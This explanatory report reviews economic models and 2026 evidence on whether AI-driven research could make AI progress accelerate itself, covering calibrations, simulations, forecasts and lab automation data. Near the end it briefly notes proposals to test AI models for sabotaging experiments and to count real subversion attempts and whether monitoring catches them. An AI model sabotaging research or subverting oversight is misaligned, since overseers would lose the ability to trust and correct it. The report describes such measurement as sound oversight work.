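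However, the exchange rate is weak evidence because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it out of date. The formula assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower ability. Yudkowsky's remark that no number of chimpanzees could do one person's intellectual work is an objection to that assumption.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

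Researchers who use a single number for capability also assume that AI systems improve at everything together. Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern.

For self-improvement, the important difference is between skill at improving algorithms and skill at the rest of the economy's work. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capability, C₁, and broad capability, C₂. Write ε(y, x) for the elasticity of y with respect to x, and Ȧ for dA/dt. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates on its own if

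ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

This condition does not include broad capability, so AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms whether or not it became more useful to a hospital or a law firm.

For broad capability to accelerate as well, the total must exceed 1 after adding another term, the *superelasticity*:

d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A

This is the percentage by which the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes when efficiency rises by 1%. It is negative if each further efficiency gain raises broad capability less than the last.

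In an invented example, the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.5 and the narrow loop adds 0.7, for a total of 1.2. The superelasticity is −0.3, which lowers the total for broad capability to 0.9. Both quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 50% a year.

| Year | Algorithmic efficiency | Its growth rate | Broad capability | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 3.7 | 10 | 79% | 5.3 | 40% |
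| 6.0 | 100 | 126% | 12 | 32% |
| 7.5 | 1,000 | 199% | 18 | 25% |
| 10 | Infinite | Infinite | 28 | 0% |

Efficiency becomes infinite in year 10, but broad capability never exceeds 28 times its starting level. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited effective compute, today's designs and training methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks whose results no program can score.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Laboratories can train AI on tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, including algorithm design and much of coding and mathematics, but a shortage of data could hold back other skills. The researchers expect progress to be very uneven, with long-standing mathematical problems solved while messier fields barely advance.

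There is little direct evidence on the size of the superelasticity. Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is close to zero for general capability, because the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But the tests behind the ECI probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, so the line may mostly describe narrow skills. Economic results have followed benchmarks only loosely. Lewis reports that the time horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while the measured effect on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. He regards economic data as the least bad summary of AI progress, because they measure something people care about directly.

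Narrow progress could still turn quickly into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Such an algorithm could pick up skills for which little training data exists. In their equation, broad capability would suddenly become much more responsive to efficiency, perhaps after years of becoming less so.

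The argument depends on agents making discoveries of that kind. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will remain better at raising benchmark scores than at making major breakthroughs. Prime Intellect's runs fit that view because they produced no fundamentally new method, though the contest itself may explain why.

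## Fitting the models to data

To judge whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, researchers have to put numbers into the models. Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt in September 2026. In their form of the Jones model, capability accelerates on its own if

r × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

where r is the return to research, effort combines people, AI researchers and experiments, and both effects are elasticities. With almost no evidence on the middle term, they worked out how large it would have to be and checked whether that looked realistic.

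### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimated r with a shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They used a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples every year. They calculated the growth rate of effort as the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. Staff at the leading laboratories and the chips available for experiments have both grown about threefold a year. They left out a third input, the computing power that runs AI researchers, because no laboratory publishes its spending on it. Effort therefore also triples every year, so r is 1.

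For the last term they used their elasticity of 6.5, again measuring capability as C = e^ECI. This elasticity is the slope of models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute, so using it here assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does.

The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

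To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the 15% threshold, so the researchers concluded that progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think the effect is growing. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

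The feedback matters even below the threshold. At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, efficiency eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback.

### Changing the estimate of algorithmic progress

The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Using the tenfold figure in their formula raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point. The reported 9% is then above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion drawn from the threefold estimate. This calculation uses the paper's numbers, but the paper does not report it.

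However, the same numbers imply how fast the ECI should rise. The paper estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows 45-fold, and a slope of 6.5 implies that the best score should rise by about 25 points a year. Epoch AI reports a rise of about 14. To fit both the tenfold estimate and the reported rise in scores, the slope has to fall from 6.5 to about 3.7, which raises the threshold back to 13%.

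The table repeats this calculation for each estimate of algorithmic progress, using the same threefold annual growth in research effort each time. Only the 15% figure is a published result.

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Threshold per ECI point, slope 6.5 | Predicted rise in ECI per year | Threshold with the slope refitted to 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 16 | 21% |
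| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 17 | 19% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 18 | 17% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 25 | 13% |

The refitted thresholds are all above 9%. The original slope may be too steep because models with more compute also tend to be newer, so fitting a line to scores and compute can attribute gains to compute that came from better algorithms. The correction depends on how fast training compute has grown, and data on that since 2024 are scarce. But with efficiency growing tenfold, 9% would be enough only if compute had grown by less than about 30% a year.

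Growth in research effort is also uncertain, largely because the calibration leaves out AI labour. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI labour is growing far faster than staff or chips. If AI labour makes up 10% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, total effort grows more than fourfold a year. With efficiency still tripling, r drops to about 0.76 and the threshold rises to 20%. If AI labour makes up only 1% of spending, the threshold barely changes. Nobody outside the laboratories knows which of these shares is closer to the actual one.

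### How productive researchers have become

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

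METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR's own survey of technical workers gave gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those workers had different jobs and tools, so the lower figure does not directly refute the higher one.

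Even if the estimate of four were accurate, it would cover only people's output, and research has other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If salaries are also a third of research spending and the inputs combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, making everyone four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6. The table spreads this and other reported gains over the same 16 ECI points.

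| Reported gain | Size | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times | 13% |
| Output, as estimated by Anthropic staff | 4 times | 9% |
| Research effort, if staff output rose fourfold and staff are a third of the input | 1.6 times | 3% |
| Output in METR's survey, upper end | 2 times | 4% |
| Output in METR's survey, lower end | 1.4 times | 2% |

The highest figure is the least reliable because it measures quantity of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code goes into work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no one would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years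 of research would exaggerate their value.

There is one strong reason to think 9% could be too low. The figure is an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on what the next ECI point adds. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the original threshold. The average also mixes data on two models, because the staff rated Mythos Preview while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. Measuring the latest step properly would require comparing the same researchers' work with two successive models.

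Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle term, without a survey. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, the value of capability relative to the number of copies. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. If it is 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. If it is 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The evidence for γ is weak, but this method also suggests that the threshold was still some way off.

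### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The calibration is based on present conditions, but in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulated what might happen after AI takes over all AI research. In their scenario, 30 fast AI systems replace each researcher while the stock of chips stays constant.

The simulation proceeds one doubling of software at a time. To represent the limits of software, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when no improvement is left. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

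| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Percentage rise in the speed of progress from 1% more parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, software would then improve 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the result was 28 times, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

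Their median for r started from an estimate for computer vision, which they adjusted five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Laboratories also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
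| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and any of them can change the conclusion. For example, leaving out only the adjustment for improvements after pretraining would lower the final figure to about 0.8, so progress in a typical run would slow down instead of speeding up. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, which avoids the hard ceiling that an elasticity below 1 would impose.

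The estimate of the room for improvement is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ operations, about four factors of ten more than the roughly 10²⁴ a person uses to learn everything they learn in a lifetime. They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far less than a network of that size should get under the rules for training language models. Longer training, better teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints might add another 4 to 14 factors of ten. They lower the upper end from 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

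In 57% of the runs, software improvements alone produced at least three years of AI progress in one year, measured at the 2020–24 pace. (Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.) In 18% of the runs, they produced at least ten years of progress in one year. These probabilities depend much less on the feedback loop than one might expect. The last column shows the result if software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there, with no feedback and no limit. This calculation uses the same range for the initial speed-up, with every doubling of speed equally likely.

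| Progress at the old pace | Time taken | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance runs in which it slows. The one-year probabilities therefore depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up, which relies heavily on the opinions of a few researchers. Feedback matters much more for short bursts, because a run that accelerates can reach a very high speed for a few months before it approaches the limit.

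One objection to such a simulation is that thousands of runs make guessed inputs look precise. Davidson and Houlden raise it themselves under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and they offer an online version in which readers can enter their own figures. Their broad conclusion is that progress would probably be more than three times as fast for a year, and possibly more than ten times. They defend it by pointing out that it also holds in two variants of the model.

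In one variant, the laboratory has to retrain its models from scratch, and the results hardly change. The other lets AI's contribution build up over five years before full automation. The chance of three years' progress in one year is then 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress rises to 32%, partly because this variant starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. The conclusion therefore does not depend on those details of the model's structure. The variants test the inputs less well, because both rely on most of the same guesses.

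The probabilities also apply only once a laboratory has automated all its research, whenever that may be. In a 2025 study by METR that Cunningham and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong records in forecasting. These forecasters had to allow for full automation coming later or not at all, so their estimates can be consistent with Davidson and Houlden's much higher ones.

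### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland supported AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, with a research supplement. They relied less on estimates of r and more on estimates of how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without help from AI, according to Davidson and Houlden. A forecaster can then divide that time by how many times faster AI makes research. For example, if AI makes research five times as fast, a step that would take people ten years takes two.

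The supplement estimates speed-ups for successive kinds of AI. A *superhuman coder*, which matches the best people at programming but not at choosing research directions, would speed up progress by a factor of 5. A *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best people at research as a whole, would speed it up by a factor of 417. These estimates come from considering particular ways to save effort, such as running smaller experiments, choosing better ones and wasting less computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland also interviewed AI researchers, who thought a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow them by about 40%.

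This method avoids measuring r from sparse historical data, and it allows for differences in ability that the Jones model leaves out. But it requires estimates of the time people would need and the size of each speed-up, and nobody can observe either yet. The gap between 5 and 417 also shows how much depends on research judgement, the ability that separates the coder from the researcher. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their own model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in the supplement. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would raise algorithmic efficiency more than tenfold.

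Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon instead have to choose the shape of the curve. Anthropic puts the horizon of its best model at about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. It describes the trend as a doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But across these three points, the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. A curve fitted to these points alone would show the doubling slowing down, while the longer record suggests it has sped up.

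Both forecasts in the table have the next doubling taking four months. In one, every later doubling also takes four months, while in the other, each takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Start | Start |
| One month of work | 15 months | 13 months |
| Ten years of work | 43 months | 27 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

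These forecasts would be hard to distinguish using data from the next year, since they differ by only two months on when AI can do a month of work. The horizon in the last row becomes infinite only because of the 10% assumption. A starting horizon of one minute would give the same date, as long as the next doubling still took four months. Anyone who builds this assumption into a forecast therefore needs evidence for it beyond a good fit to past horizons.

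### Evidence from inside the laboratories

In 2026 the laboratories began publishing measurements of their own research. These cover different parts of the models, but none directly measures the middle term of the calibration.

| Evidence | Result | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Claude "leads" 26% of the work | The share of tasks that AI does |
| OpenAI's success rate on research tasks | 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours | The difficulty of tasks that AI can take over |
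| OpenAI's use of research compute | Share for internal coding by AI up 100-fold in six months | The growth of AI labour |
| Anthropic's test on training code | About 52 times as fast as the starting code | Narrow capability |
| Anthropic's test of next steps | Claude's choice better in 64% of difficult cases | Whether human judgement remains a bottleneck |
| METR's examination of Anthropic's data | Development about twice as fast as a year earlier | The combined effect of all inputs and feedback |

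Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

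These shares are a poor measure of how much faster the work went. If they measure working time, and the AI-led 26% took people no time, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. If everything at AL3 or above took no time, the limit would be 10 times or a little more. The actual speed-up depends on how long people spend giving instructions and checking results, which the index does not record.

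In the network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth becomes explosive when AI does 13% of tasks in every sector, including chip design and the production of ordinary goods. Anthropic's 26% is also higher than 13%, but it covers only software research. With the round numbers used earlier for that model, doing 26% of software research contributes 0.26 towards the required total of 1, even if supervised work counts in full.

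The ratings may be unreliable. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that labs have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. A steep rise measured the same way each time is still informative, but comparing 26% with another company's figure would be unwise.

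The test on training code is easier to interpret because it has a fixed goal. Each new Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training became 52 times faster. It does support the prediction that narrow capability will improve quickly where a program can check the answer. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models still had low success rates on complex debugging problems.

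The evidence on research judgement is less clear. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point, asked for a next step, and had another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compare the answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher in 51% of these cases and Mythos Preview in 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but the 64% does not mean that it usually chooses better than a researcher.

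In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which it would need to do to strengthen the feedback loop.

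As AI writes more code, checking that code takes up more of the remaining time. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company has partly automated review, and estimates that an automatic check of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. If people must find the rest, the time they need for review could limit the gains from faster coding.

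METR's finding that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier comes closest to measuring the outcome the models try to predict. But it doesn't establish whether progress would keep accelerating with outside inputs held constant, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips over that year. Feedback below the threshold could also explain the doubling, since at the calibration's strength of 0.56 it would eventually more than double the pace. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much each input grew. METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

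### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues end their review of the data by listing what they would like laboratories to release. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending divides between inputs, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, some of which overlap with that list. The table shows the measures that would help fit the models.

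| Measurement | Requested by | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, including compute used after pretraining | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Compute needed each year to reach a fixed score, for both training and running models | Chan and colleagues | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Cunningham and colleagues | Whether better algorithms need more compute |
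| Number of researchers and their seniority | Both | Growth in human research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in all research effort |
| How compute divides between experiments and running AI researchers | Both | The weight of each input |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chan and colleagues | How far capital is replacing labour |
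| Trials of how much extra capability raises productivity | Cunningham and colleagues | The effect of capability on effort |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Chan and colleagues | Where people still add something |
| Scores on AI research tasks, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time | Chan and colleagues | Which tasks AI speeds up and where people become the bottleneck |
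| What a given sum buys when spent on agents, people or both, on real training problems | Cunningham and colleagues | How soon returns to AI labour diminish |
| Spending on data, and the response of funding to better models | Cunningham and colleagues | The loops through data and income |

Chan and colleagues regard headcount, the division of compute and compute's share of spending as relatively straightforward to track. Controlled trials would cost much more, because a laboratory has to recruit skilled people and give matching tasks to each group. But they would also provide the best estimate of the middle term of the calibration, where a difference of a few percentage points per ECI point can change the conclusion.

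No single measure is enough. If compute takes up a growing share of a laboratory's spending, AI could be replacing researchers, or the laboratory could be running larger experiments with the same staff. Time records could help distinguish the two, since researchers would spend less time on coding and more on planning or review if AI were taking over their work.

The other measures that Chan and colleagues propose concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. They want laboratories to test how prone their models are to sabotaging experiments, and whether monitoring would catch it. Laboratories would also count real attempts at subversion and the defects in AI-written work that get past each level of review. They would record how far AI takes part in major decisions and which actions it may take without human approval. The growth models have no variables for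 any of this, although a laboratory that slowed its research to check AI's work more carefully would change the speed that the models try to predict.

Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep some of these figures private. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and publish only industry totals where necessary. Anthropic has begun to release some of its own figures. Raj reports that about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work in one week of July 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Both figures would be more useful for fitting the models if Anthropic also published the cost of running those agents as a share of its research spending.
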